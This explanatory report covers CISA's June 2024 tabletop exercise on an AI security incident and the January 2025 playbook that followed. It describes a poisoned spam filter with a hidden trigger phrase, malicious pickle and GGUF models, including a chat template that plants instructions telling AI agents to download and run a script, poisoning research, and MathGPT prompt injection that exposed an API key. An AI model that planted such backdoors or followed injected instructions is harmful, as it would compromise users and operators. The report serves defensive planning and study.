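# CISA's June 2024 tabletop exercise on an AI security incident

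## Why CISA held the exercise, and who took part

On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 people from government and industry to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. For four hours, they talked through how they would respond to an invented attack on an AI system. CISA wanted material for a playbook, a guide to how companies and governments should work together in a real attack of this kind. In a press release the next day, it said it would publish the playbook by the end of the year.

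### The agency and its partnership with companies

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the defence of civilian government networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and banking. Private companies own most of that infrastructure and build nearly all the AI systems that concern CISA, so the agency relies heavily on their cooperation.

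CISA works with its partners mainly through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which it founded in 2021. In *Extending the Breadth and Depth of our Partnerships*, JCDC associate director Clayton Romans describes it as a collective of industry and government partners and "not a specific team or organization". JCDC's earlier joint plans covered subjects such as open-source software in industrial control systems and incident response for water utilities.

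The legal authority for the exercise comes from Section 1715 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, now the U.S. Code's *Joint cyber planning office* section. It set up an office inside CISA to write cyber defence plans for public bodies and private firms. Congress told the office to write those plans with companies wherever practicable, and to help partners rehearse them using scenarios. An event like the one in Reston falls within that duty. Congress also required the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Justice Department, US Cyber Command and other federal bodies to be represented in the office. The office must consult companies, but they don't have to take part.

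JCDC.AI is the part of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative that deals with AI. CISA describes it as a planning effort to build a working community of AI providers, firms that sell security for AI, and operators of critical infrastructure.

### From the executive order to Reston

The policy behind the exercise dates from 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad directive on the safety and security of AI. Among other things, the order required the Department of Homeland Security to apply safety standards to critical infrastructure and to address the use of AI to build weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cybersecurity Agency Outlines Approach to AI for Cyberdefense*.

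CISA responded within weeks. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (CISA, 2023) sorted its work into five "lines of effort" and, under the third, announced that it would create JCDC.AI. The same page lists tabletop exercises among the expected outcomes. CISA would measure success on that line by the number of publications and engagements that raise awareness of AI risks and of ways to manage them. This is a low bar, because an exercise counts towards it whatever the participants learn.

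CISA's alert *Priorities of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative for 2024* (2024) followed on 12 February. CISA's *2024 JCDC Priorities* lists all six priorities, one of which is to reduce the risk AI poses to critical infrastructure. The others cover state-backed hackers (chiefly Chinese), planning for major incidents, election security, ransomware and safer software design. In April, CISA also issued AI security guidelines for infrastructure operators, and the department launched an advisory board on AI safety, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

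A separate exercise for AI would make sense if an attack on an AI system requires a different response plan from a typical hack, as participants said it will in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. CISA's roadmap, however, said that AI systems are software and that "fundamental security practices still apply" to them, which suggests that existing plans for responding to a hack should cover much of what is needed.

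The two positions can be reconciled. Patching, access control and backups work much the same way for a server that hosts a model as for any other server, but several of the companies that mattered were new to CISA. Romans told CyberScoop that part of the job was "establishing the lexicon" with them and connecting them to firms JCDC already knew. He told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at each company when something goes wrong with AI, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government.

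### The objectives, and what counted as an AI incident

CISA set four objectives, which it later published for this exercise and a second one together on CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page. In plain words, they were to:

- find out what information companies and governments could usefully share when a cyber incident involves an AI-enabled system;
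- look at how companies actually respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages;
- find the weak points in government and industry response plans, in information sharing, and in organisations' ability to keep going during and after a serious AI incident;
- establish what the federal government, industry and foreign partners can each offer, what each needs, and what each would put first when they share information and work together.

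Information sharing appears in three of the four objectives. The official wording uses the verbs "explore", "examine", "identify" and "assess", which suit an agency still collecting facts. No objective sets a pass-or-fail standard for participants.

To discuss AI incidents, the players needed to agree on what one is. CISA's definition starts from three properties that security specialists have long used to describe what an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see something. An intruder breaches it by copying a model's weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system. An attacker can destroy it through data poisoning, which slips altered examples into the data a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. Availability means that the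 system works when people need it. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding an AI service with requests until customers cannot get through.

For the exercise, an AI incident was an event that endangers any of these three properties in an AI system, in other systems that the AI enables or creates, or in information stored on them. If an AI tool writes the code for a payment system and the code contains a security flaw, a break-in through that flaw can count as an AI incident even if nobody tampered with the AI. Romans also distinguished between danger to an AI system and danger to a system that an AI has created when speaking to CyberScoop.

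CISA added the requirement that an event be serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and need someone to intervene. This excludes the everyday errors of AI models, which would otherwise overwhelm any reporting arrangement. Read literally, it would also exclude a breach of confidentiality such as the theft of a model's weights, which can be copied without changing the model's behaviour. Such a theft may be among the worst things that can happen to an AI company.

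The definition also excludes most attacks that only use AI as a tool. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails to a hospital has not caused an AI incident in this sense, since the target is ordinary email. CISA had taken a broader view in its roadmap, where it mentioned exercises on "AI-enhanced attacks", and the discussion in Reston seems to have included such attacks too. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that the group had speculated about future attack methods "leveraging AI".

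### What a discussion can test

A tabletop exercise is a guided conversation in which a facilitator describes an imaginary emergency and the players say what they would do, without touching a live system. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from FEMA, the US disaster-response agency, distinguishes a basic form, in which the situation stays fixed, from a more advanced one, in which scripted messages, which planners call injects, change the situation as the players respond. CISA's June exercise had three modules. CISA did not release their content at first, but it later released the scenario, an attack on a fictional company.

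Tabletop exercises are cheap and good at exposing misunderstandings. Two companies may discover that they mean different things by "compromised", or a security chief may realise that the firm's response plan leaves out the supplier of its AI model. But players only describe what they would do, and people tend to overrate themselves. Discussion cannot establish whether a company's monitoring would detect poisoned data, or how many days its engineers would need to restore a clean version of a model. To test that, organisations need what FEMA calls operations-based exercises, in which staff actually make the calls. The largest of these also involve moving people and equipment.

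Another limit of the June exercise was that it took place before there was a plan to check, which is often the purpose of a tabletop. FEMA uses the term "workshop" for a meeting held to build a product such as a new procedure, and the Reston event had much in common with one.

Much of what the players had to settle was who may tell what to whom. A company that has just found an intruder in its AI system holds facts that could protect others and could also embarrass it, help a competitor or tip off the attacker. Security teams manage this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that the sender attaches to information to show how far it may travel. An international association of incident-response teams, FIRST, maintains the protocol. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) gives these meanings:

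| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only; in a meeting, the people present |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider community, by default everyone who works in cyber defence, but never through public channels |
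| CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose a cloud company learns that attackers have tampered with an AI model its customers use. Under AMBER, it can warn the customers who need to protect themselves, but under AMBER+STRICT it has to ask the sender first. CISA notes that the company may still use the information to protect those customers without passing it on. If a speaker gives no label, listeners should assume that the information is CLEAR, which some people may not expect.

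The labels have no legal force. They depend on trust between sender and recipient, and they do not override freedom-of-information laws or any other legal duty. A company that wants legal protection for what it shares has to rely mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

### Who was in the room

CISA named 13 companies and five other federal agencies as participants. CyberScoop counted 15 companies, and also listed a US military unit and four foreign agencies that observed. The company counts do not conflict, since CISA's list ends with "other leading technology firms".

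| Kind | Named participants |
|---|---|
| AI developers, cloud firms and their suppliers | OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA (AI chips), Palantir (data-analysis software), Scale AI (training data) |
| Established security firms | Palo Alto Networks, Cisco (also a maker of network equipment) |
| AI-security start-ups | Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Robust Intelligence |
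| US agencies | CISA, FBI, NSA, Department of Defense, Department of Justice, Office of the Director of National Intelligence; also the Cyber National Mission Force, according to CyberScoop |
| Foreign agencies, as observers, according to CyberScoop | Australian Cyber Security Centre, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom |

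The list of government participants looks much like the one Congress wrote into law in 2021. The four foreign agencies come from the United States' partners in the Five Eyes, its closest intelligence-sharing arrangement.

The companies in the first row build or run AI systems, or supply the parts, and would be the victims in a real incident. The six in the next two rows took part mainly as sellers of security. Some companies do both. Microsoft has a large security business, and IBM's spokesman in the press release was the head of X-Force, its security arm. Including the start-ups made sense because they had studied attacks on AI models more closely than most. But the sellers also had a commercial interest in the threat appearing large. Ten companies, most of them security sellers, supplied statements for CISA's press release, and Robust Intelligence's technology chief used his to call AI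 applications "high-value targets". All ten praised the exercise and none mentioned anything that had gone badly, so the statements are weak evidence of how it went.

The named companies do not include Google, Meta or Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers of the time, though one or two of them may have been among the unnamed firms. A clearer gap was that no power company, bank or hospital was named, although these were the organisations whose AI systems CISA most wanted to protect. CISA waited until the second exercise, later in the year, to involve companies that build AI into critical infrastructure.

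### In what sense it was the first

CISA called the event "the federal government's inaugural tabletop exercise with the private sector" on responses to AI security incidents. It was claiming only that the event was the first federal exercise to include companies and focus on responding to security incidents that involve AI systems.

At least two earlier exercises had an AI theme. On 15 and 16 December 2023, election officials from all 15 of Arizona's counties met in Mesa to practise for the 2024 elections. The exercise centred on deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio made with AI) and other AI-made disruptions. Participants and observers included CISA, the FBI, the Justice Department, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop Exercises*. Several of these organisations also took part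 in the Reston exercise six months later. But the Mesa exercise was run by a state and treated AI as a tool for deceiving voters.

The same month, the second-ranking officials of the FBI, the CIA and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security met in the White House Situation Room. They spent nearly an hour on a scenario in which Chinese operatives had made an AI-generated video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. No agency offered to take the lead in telling the public, as Lyngaas of CNN reported in *Biden officials confront limits of federal response in exercise preparing for 2024 election threats*. This drill was federal, but Lyngaas mentions no companies, and the scenario again involved using AI to manipulate public opinion.

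Both cases are consistent with CISA's claim as the agency worded it, but some looser versions in the press are wrong. CyberScoop wrote that the federal government had held its first tabletop exercise for AI, which the Situation Room drill contradicts. Axios was closer to the facts when it described the exercise as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack on a critical AI system.

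## The simulated incident, day by day

CISA's scenario follows an invented company through 64 days, in three modules. The players had four hours to work through it. According to CISA, its director, Jen Easterly, opened the event, and Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division closed it.

The scenario was public by 18 June 2024, when WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, told its members in *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) that CISA had published the document and encouraged them to consider reusing it. Axios had reported the day before that CISA had not disclosed what the players simulated, as is standard practice for tabletops, and CyberScoop wrote that the agency had released no details of the modules. Either CISA posted the scenario after the reporters had asked, or the reporters missed it. It is still the only scenario on CISA's page about the exercise series.

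### What the players heard

On Day 1, the company receives an alert about phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or opening something harmful. It seems well prepared because it has just fine-tuned its AI email filter, Spam-A-Less. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further for a particular job, in this case filtering email.

The next two pieces of news have no obvious link: a boast posted on the darknet, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software, and an early release of a chat model called LightningChat. A flood of phishing emails follows, and the players learn of a download page for the model on Meltingface.ai. The name of this fictional site plays on Hugging Face, the public library where AI developers share models.

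A similar case appears at another firm. The players also learn the two root causes: tampered training data used for the filter and a malicious model that staff had downloaded. The remaining injects deal with who is told about the incident, and include a briefing for the company's board, a closed roundtable and a public speech.

According to WaterISAC, CISA gave each module discussion questions and a list of intended outcomes. In line with the exercise's objectives, the main questions were meant to draw out how companies would investigate, what they would tell others and when.

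The order of the injects makes those questions hard. A flood of phishing looks like an ordinary email problem, and a security team has little reason at first to suspect that someone has made its own filter let the messages in. If the company warns others at that stage, it passes on facts it only half understands, but waiting until it knows the root causes leaves other firms exposed. The similar case makes the dilemma concrete, because each of the two firms may have evidence that the other needs.

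In the closing events, how much the company can share depends on the audience. At a closed roundtable, speakers can use the Traffic Light Protocol's RED label to keep information in the room, but a public speech can contain only what the company is willing to let anyone know, including the attacker.

### The attack in causal order

The players pieced the attack together from its effects and learned only late that it had begun with the training data. A spam filter of this kind learns from emails already labeled, for example, "safe" or "harmful". Some of the training data for Spam-A-Less was open-source, which means that anyone may download it and, in many projects, contribute to it. The attacker had poisoned this data so that the filter learned to pass any email containing a secret phrase. The simplest way to do that is to add emails that contain the phrase and are labeled "safe".

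Security researchers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it a trigger. Normal testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. The test emails do not contain the trigger, so the filter sorts them correctly.

The attacker also had to hide the phrase from people reading the email, so they wrote it in white text on a white background. The filter could still read the phrase because it ignores text colour.

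The email led staff to the fake model, and some of them downloaded it. CISA's document gives the fake model's name and version inconsistently, so anyone reusing the scenario should settle on one name first, or players may think there are two fakes.

When staff loaded the model, it ran malicious code. With some file formats, loading a model is closer to running a program than to opening a document. Many models come in a format called pickle, a common way to save Python objects. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and the computer carries out those instructions as soon as someone loads the file. The software-security company JFrog explained how this works a few months before the exercise, in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*.

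From then on, the attacker received the questions that staff typed and the answers they got back, some of which contained proprietary data. Stealing data this way takes little effort, because employees select the interesting material themselves when they paste it into a chat.

### How much of it is peculiar to AI

Most of these steps would be familiar to a security team that had never dealt with AI. Spammers have long used invisible text, and the lure is ordinary phishing. The malicious download is a supply chain attack, which reaches its victim through software, data or models obtained from someone else. AI matters here mainly as a way to deliver the malicious code, since an employee who would never run an unknown program may willingly load an unknown model.

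An engineer can find a hole in a conventional filter by reading its rules, but the rule that Spam-A-Less learned is spread across the model's weights, where nobody can simply look it up. The poisoned filter is also harder to repair than the computers on which staff loaded the fake model, which the company can wipe. To trust its filter again, the company would have to find the bad examples and retrain without them, or replace the filter.

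In *Thoughts*, josephtlucas, a commentator on the exercise, asked what separates an AI security incident from a traditional one and doubted that the distinction matters much. His first impression was that AI is just a technique, and that the fields adopting it already have processes robust enough to adapt. He also argued that defenders gain most from detecting intruders quickly, because prevention will sometimes fail.

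The fake model supports his view, because a team watching for unusual outgoing traffic could have caught it without knowing anything about AI. The backdoor supports it less. Security teams usually look for a changed file or a strange login on their own systems, and the backdoor might leave neither, because the tampering took place in somebody else's data.

### The players who came late

As an experiment with the format, CISA kept a group of government players out of Modules 1 and 2 and brought them in at Module 3 with no knowledge of what had happened. The companies then had to brief them from scratch. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* described this arrangement and the bypassed email filter in June 2024.

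Bringing in newcomers was a clever way to address a weakness of exercises about information sharing. In a typical tabletop, everyone hears the same injects, so the players have nothing to share and can only discuss sharing in the abstract. Here, the companies had to decide what mattered, in what order to tell it to the newcomers, and how sure they were of it. In real incidents, too, officials often arrive after the company has been at work for weeks and has stopped explaining its terms.

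The experiment tested companies' ability to explain an AI incident more than their willingness to do so. Participants in Reston did not risk a lawsuit or a fall in the share price by describing a simulated break-in. The difficulty may lie in willingness, according to josephtlucas, who suggested that channels for sharing might already exist and that companies hold back because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. He added that a company may see the Justice Department differently from the Defense Department. A briefing to a mixed group of officials hides that difference.

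### How little poison it takes

Romans told Axios that the incident explored "threats we are seeing now". That was a fair description of malicious models in 2024, but the evidence for the poisoned filter came from research, and some of the best of it appeared after the exercise.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest poisoning experiments up to that time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. The answer matters because large models train on so much text that most attackers could not plant even a tiny share of it.

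The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful attack would make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then write gibberish.

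The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

A second set of experiments is closer to the Spam-A-Less case because it involved fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger, much like a filter that blocks harmful emails unless they contain a certain phrase. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and it hardly changed when the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

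The poisoned models also behaved normally when the trigger was absent, even if the prompt contained a similar phrase. So a company like the fictional one in CISA's exercise could not count on diluting the poisoned data with clean data, or on finding the backdoor by chance in testing. In one of the other experiments, further training on clean text did weaken a backdoor, but slowly.

None of this proves that the attack on Spam-A-Less would work. The researchers did not test email filters or show a complete attack that survives the later training a commercial model goes through. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautioned that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argued that getting any material into the chosen training set is a more basic problem for attackers than the number of documents. Defenders have an advantage because they move second and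 can inspect both the data and the finished model.

The company in CISA's scenario uses open-source data, which solves the attacker's problem of access. The attacker must still guess who will train on that data and for what purpose. Someone targeting a particular company would probably find an easier way in. The method makes more sense for an attacker who poisons a popular data set and waits to see who uses it. In that case, one would expect a similar incident at a second firm.

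### Malicious models on public sites

The evidence for the fake model is much firmer. In early 2024, JFrog reported finding around 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. One gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it. Hugging Face scanned for such files and marked them "unsafe", but people could still download them.

It is less clear how many of these were real attacks. JFrog judged that most "malicious" uploads came from researchers trying to show that code would run, for instance by opening the computer's calculator. Its staff also connected a decoy machine to one of the suspicious servers, but no commands arrived, and the connection dropped after a day.

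A case from May 2026 resembles CISA's story more closely. HiddenLayer, one of the start-ups in the exercise, described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Somebody had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added instructions to run a file. On Windows computers, that file downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

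The fake model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the number was almost certainly inflated. Nearly all of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that followed machine-made patterns.

The attacker in this case reached victims through a high place on a popular list, so no poisoned filter or phishing email was needed. The theft was also more serious, because stolen passwords can give an attacker access to everything else an employee can use, while the company in CISA's exercise lost chat records, some of them sensitive.

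Estimates of how common such models are vary widely. Protect AI, another participant in the exercise, scanned 1.41 million collections of model files on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models (*4M Models Scanned*, 2025). In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public collections on the site and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

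Protect AI and Düzgün counted different things. "Suspicious" is a broad category, and Protect AI sells protection against what falls into it. Düzgün counted only malicious models in GGUF, a format that people commonly use to run language models on their own computers, so the five leave out threats in other formats, such as HiddenLayer's fake. Even so, the small number suggests that an employee who chooses a model at random is very unlikely to pick a malicious one. The danger is that someone steers the employee to one, as the email in CISA's scenario did.

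Three of the five models also used a secret phrase, but without poisoned training data. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that wraps each message in extra text before the model reads it. In the models uploaded by timdedid, Düzgün found a template that checked the user's message for a trigger phrase. If it found the phrase, it inserted a fake instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. An attacker can get the effect of a backdoor this way by editing a few lines of text, without influencing how a model is trained.

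### What CISA left out

In the scenario, AI is only a target or a disguise. People write the phishing emails, plant the data and collect the stolen chats, and no AI system acts on its own. That was a reasonable choice for 2024, but it has dated quickly. In July 2026, the real Hugging Face reported a fully autonomous cyberattack, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026).

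The company loses data, but no critical service, such as a hospital or power station, fails either. This is odd for an agency whose main concern is critical infrastructure, though it suits the participants, who came mostly from technology and security firms and had the expertise to discuss a stolen chat log. A failing service would have forced them to make choices that the scenario leaves out, such as whether to switch off an AI system that people depend on before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

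CISA included two larger matters only as spare questions. One was when to contact law enforcement, although the FBI and the Justice Department both had people at the exercise. A company that contacts law enforcement early may help catch the attacker, but it gives up some control over the evidence and the timing of any announcement. The other was what would count as a "national-scale AI incident". Nothing in the scenario's 64 days comes close to one, so the players could finish the exercise without deciding who would be in charge of such an incident.

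## From the exercise to the January 2025 playbook

Participants who spoke publicly about the June exercise approved of it, but they talked more about the contacts they had made than about what they had discovered. For Clayton Romans, the main benefit was knowing whom to call. He told CyberScoop that CISA was laying the groundwork for working with "these key companies, likely future key companies" and the government bodies with a role to play. Kyle Wilhoit of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that the exercise had helped identify potential new threats, though Axios reported no examples.

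Omar Santos, a security engineer at Cisco, wrote a longer account. He considered trust between companies and government fundamental to any response, and he wanted regular exercises. He also warned that attackers increasingly target open-source models and code libraries. That fits the scenario, in which both the poisoned data and the fake model came from outside the company. But security firms were already giving the same warning before June, so Santos may have held this view before he came to Reston.

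### Lucas's objection

The most critical account came from josephtlucas, the commentator who doubted that AI incidents differ much from other security incidents. He is Joseph Lucas of NVIDIA, one of the companies CISA named as participants. According to NVIDIA's profile *Joseph Lucas*, he is a principal offensive security researcher, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, and he previously served in the army at US Cyber Command. He had therefore worked in both government and industry, which CISA wanted to bring together.

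Lucas thought CISA had run the exercise very well and should hold more. He complained that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve as a whole. What a company can safely say depends on the information, who sends it and who receives it. He proposed starting with individual organisations and asking what each lacks that others could supply.

He also pointed out that a large collaborative group may contain a company's customers, competitors and suppliers. For example, a cloud company that finds a flaw in a model it buys may want to tell the supplier at once, its customers when there is a fix, and its competitors not at all. Lucas therefore called for much finer rules on who receives what, and on what to remove before sharing, than membership of one group can provide. He accepted that CISA had to start somewhere and said he would find it hard to write a protocol that suited everyone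 at once.

### No published findings

CISA does not appear to have published any findings from the June exercise. Its page on the exercise series describes only the scenario, and its *2024 Year in Review* says only that the two exercises "contributed" to the playbook. CISA was more open about a national exercise held the same year, for which it released an after-action report with numbered findings, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024).

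There may be a good reason for the difference, since companies speak more freely about gaps in their response plans when they do not expect those gaps to become public. Still, CISA could have published a summary without names. Because it did not, outsiders must rely on the few participants who chose to comment.

The number of people who attended the June exercise is uncertain. CISA's review gives more than 100, but its press release at the time gave more than 50. The lower figure fits better with later ones, because Scale AI counted more than 90 people at the second exercise and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, put the total for both at about 150.

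### Testing a draft

CISA held the second exercise in September 2024 at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco. Participants used a draft of the playbook to work through an AI incident in financial services. Infrastructure operators, who were not on June's list of participants, joined the AI companies.

Setting the exercise in the financial sector made the discussion usefully harder, because a bank has to keep serving its customers while it investigates, and it answers to financial regulators as well as dealing with CISA. The players could also test the draft playbook by seeing which instructions they would be unable or unwilling to follow. CISA has not said what it changed in the draft afterwards.

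Scale AI's account of the day gives Lucas some support. The company distinguished the security of a model itself from that of the outer layers, where a business connects the model to its ordinary software and data, and argued that traditional cybersecurity has the most to contribute in those layers.

CISA published the playbook on 14 January 2025, two weeks after its original deadline. It had changed the working title, *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook*, to *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The change was recent enough that Santos still used the old name in CISA's press release that day. The new title suits the contents better, because the playbook covers unexploited security flaws and the routine exchange of warnings as well as incidents. "Cybersecurity" also makes it clearer that the playbook does not deal with AI accidents in general.

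### A new definition of an incident

The June 2024 exercise's definition of an incident covered only events serious enough to disrupt a system and require intervention. CISA dropped that threshold in the January 2025 playbook, which defines an incident as anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of related systems and information.

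The new wording covers the theft of model weights, which the June threshold seemed to exclude, and attacks that are about to succeed. The phrase "without lawful authority" partly replaces the threshold by excluding authorised security tests and most everyday errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong.

US federal law already defined an ordinary cyber incident in nearly the same words, and CISA in effect added AI systems, and whatever they enable or create, to that definition. On this point the playbook is closer to Lucas's view than to the idea that AI incidents are a separate kind of event.

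NIST, the US standards agency, has since adopted CISA's definition as a working definition for attacks on AI, with model theft and data poisoning among its examples. NIST also proposed a second category for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction.

### How a report travels

The playbook is mainly for companies and agencies that belong to JCDC, though anyone may send information to the same email address. Before sending anything, a partner completes a short handling checklist by choosing a Traffic Light Protocol label, adding any further limits on who may see the material, and deciding whether CISA may name the partner as the source.

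CISA wants partners to share information "early and often". CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that this is because AI systems are complex and the root cause of a problem can be hard to find. A company that waits for a full explanation may wait for weeks. In the June scenario, early sharing would mean reporting the flood of phishing before anyone suspected the filter. To make such reports usable, CISA asks senders how confident they are and whether the activity is confirmed as malicious or only suspicious.

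The checklist for the report itself has nine headings:

- a description of the incident or vulnerability;
- how someone first detected it;
- weaknesses in systems and networks;
- the AI models and systems affected;
- the users or victims affected;
- wider effects, including on suppliers and critical infrastructure;
- what the organisation has done to limit the damage;
- who the attacker may be;
- technical data and analysis.

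Many of the items would apply to any computer break-in, such as the attacker's internet addresses, the times of the activity and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Others are specific to AI, including the model's name, version, architecture and source, and anything known about its training data and developer. CISA also asks which outside systems the model could reach, which matters when a company has connected a model to its email or databases. If the attacker used a malicious prompt, the report should include the prompt and the model's response. CISA accepts reports that leave some items blank.

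Partners can send the report by email or through an encrypted web form. CISA directs partners to report little-known methods of exploiting a flaw on a separate page because they are too sensitive for the ordinary channels.

The agency then sorts the report, checks it, and combines it with what it already knows. It removes identifying details and may share the result with companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, as far as the label allows. This can lead to a public warning or a private technical discussion among the organisations concerned.

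When a threat needs more than that, CISA moves to what it calls enhanced coordination. It can notify victims, share ways to detect the attack, offer its own services, or work with others to expose and disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. Several organisations may do these things at the same time. The fact sheet doesn't specify the order of these actions or how severe a threat must be before they begin, so much depends on the judgement of CISA's staff.

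### The MathGPT example

To show how the checklist works, CISA included a completed form about MathGPT, a public website that answered maths questions. The case comes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. The site sent each question to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which turned it into a short computer program. The site then ran the program and displayed the answer.

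In January 2023, someone testing the site typed instructions in place of a maths question. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that makes a model depart from the task its developer gave it. GPT-3 wrote the code the tester wanted, and the site ran it. The tester obtained the secret key the site used to pay for GPT-3 and could have used up the site's budget. Another prompt made the site stop responding. After the tester reported the problem, the developers blocked certain prompts and replaced the key.

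The AI headings cover what another company would need to check its own product: the model involved, the prompts that worked, and the fact that the site ran whatever code the model wrote. An ordinary report might have recorded only a stolen key and an outage. Running the model's code was arguably the real flaw, and it is in the software around GPT-3.

MathGPT is an easy case, however, because the attacker cooperated, the facts were already public, and the developers understood the cause. A company dealing with the poisoned filter from the June scenario might have to leave several headings nearly empty for weeks, because it would not know who had tampered with the data or which other firms had trained on it.

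### What the playbook cannot do

The playbook is voluntary. CISA states that the playbook creates no requirements and overrides no existing legal duties. CISA can ask partners to build it into their own response plans, but cannot make them report.

The agency also excluded AI safety (risks to human life, health, property or the environment) from the playbook, along with questions of fairness and ethics. Organisations must handle those under their own procedures. This division will be awkward in practice. If an intruder tampers with an AI system that helps a hospital set drug doses, the playbook covers the tampering but not the danger to patients, although the same staff would have to deal with both at the same time.

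An AI agent that causes damage without any attacker fits even less well. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA issued ten separate voluntary practices for such incidents in October 2026.

Legal protection covers less information than the checklist does. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which at the time of the playbook's release was due to expire in September 2025, protects only two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of an attacker's server or a method of getting past a security control. A "defensive measure" is a way to detect, prevent or reduce a threat, such as a rule that blocks emails containing white text on a white background.

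A company may share these two kinds of information despite other laws if it meets the act's conditions, and it does not give up legal privilege or its rights over proprietary information by doing so. The government may not release the information under the Freedom of Information Act or use it for regulatory enforcement. The act also shields companies from liability when they share through the Department of Homeland Security's process for this purpose.

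AI-related information gets no special treatment and qualifies only if it is an indicator or a defensive measure. In the June scenario, the secret phrase that opened the filter would probably count as an indicator. It is much less certain that a frank account of where the company got its training data, how it checked the data and why its tests missed the backdoor would qualify. Such an account would help other firms a great deal, but it is also the information a company's lawyers would least want to share with the government.

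### How much came from Reston

In the playbook, CISA credits the June event with guiding early drafting and the September event with helping to refine the text. Easterly said the insights of the roughly 150 participants had "shaped" the playbook. Santos, writing for Cisco on the day of publication, likewise said CISA had used insights from the exercises. These statements are plausible, but none connects a particular discussion to a particular passage.

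Several questions from June do have counterparts in the published guidance:

| Question raised in June | CISA's later guidance |
|---|---|
| What should a company tell others about an AI incident? | A checklist with nine headings, including details of the model and its training data |
| When should it tell them? | Early and often, with a note of how certain the information is |
| What can the government offer? | Victim notification, detection methods, services, and action against the attacker's infrastructure |
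| What would count as a "national-scale AI incident"? | The checklist covers effects on critical infrastructure and the federal government, but the fact sheet sets no threshold |

The resemblance does not show that the exercise produced the answers. CISA already urged infrastructure operators to report ordinary incidents so that it could warn others anonymously, and it would probably have given the same advice about AI without the Reston exercise. The exercise is more likely to have influenced the detailed questions about models, prompts and training data, but even these could have come from written comments or from the security firms' existing work. Comparing drafts from before and after each exercise would settle much of this, but CISA has not released any.

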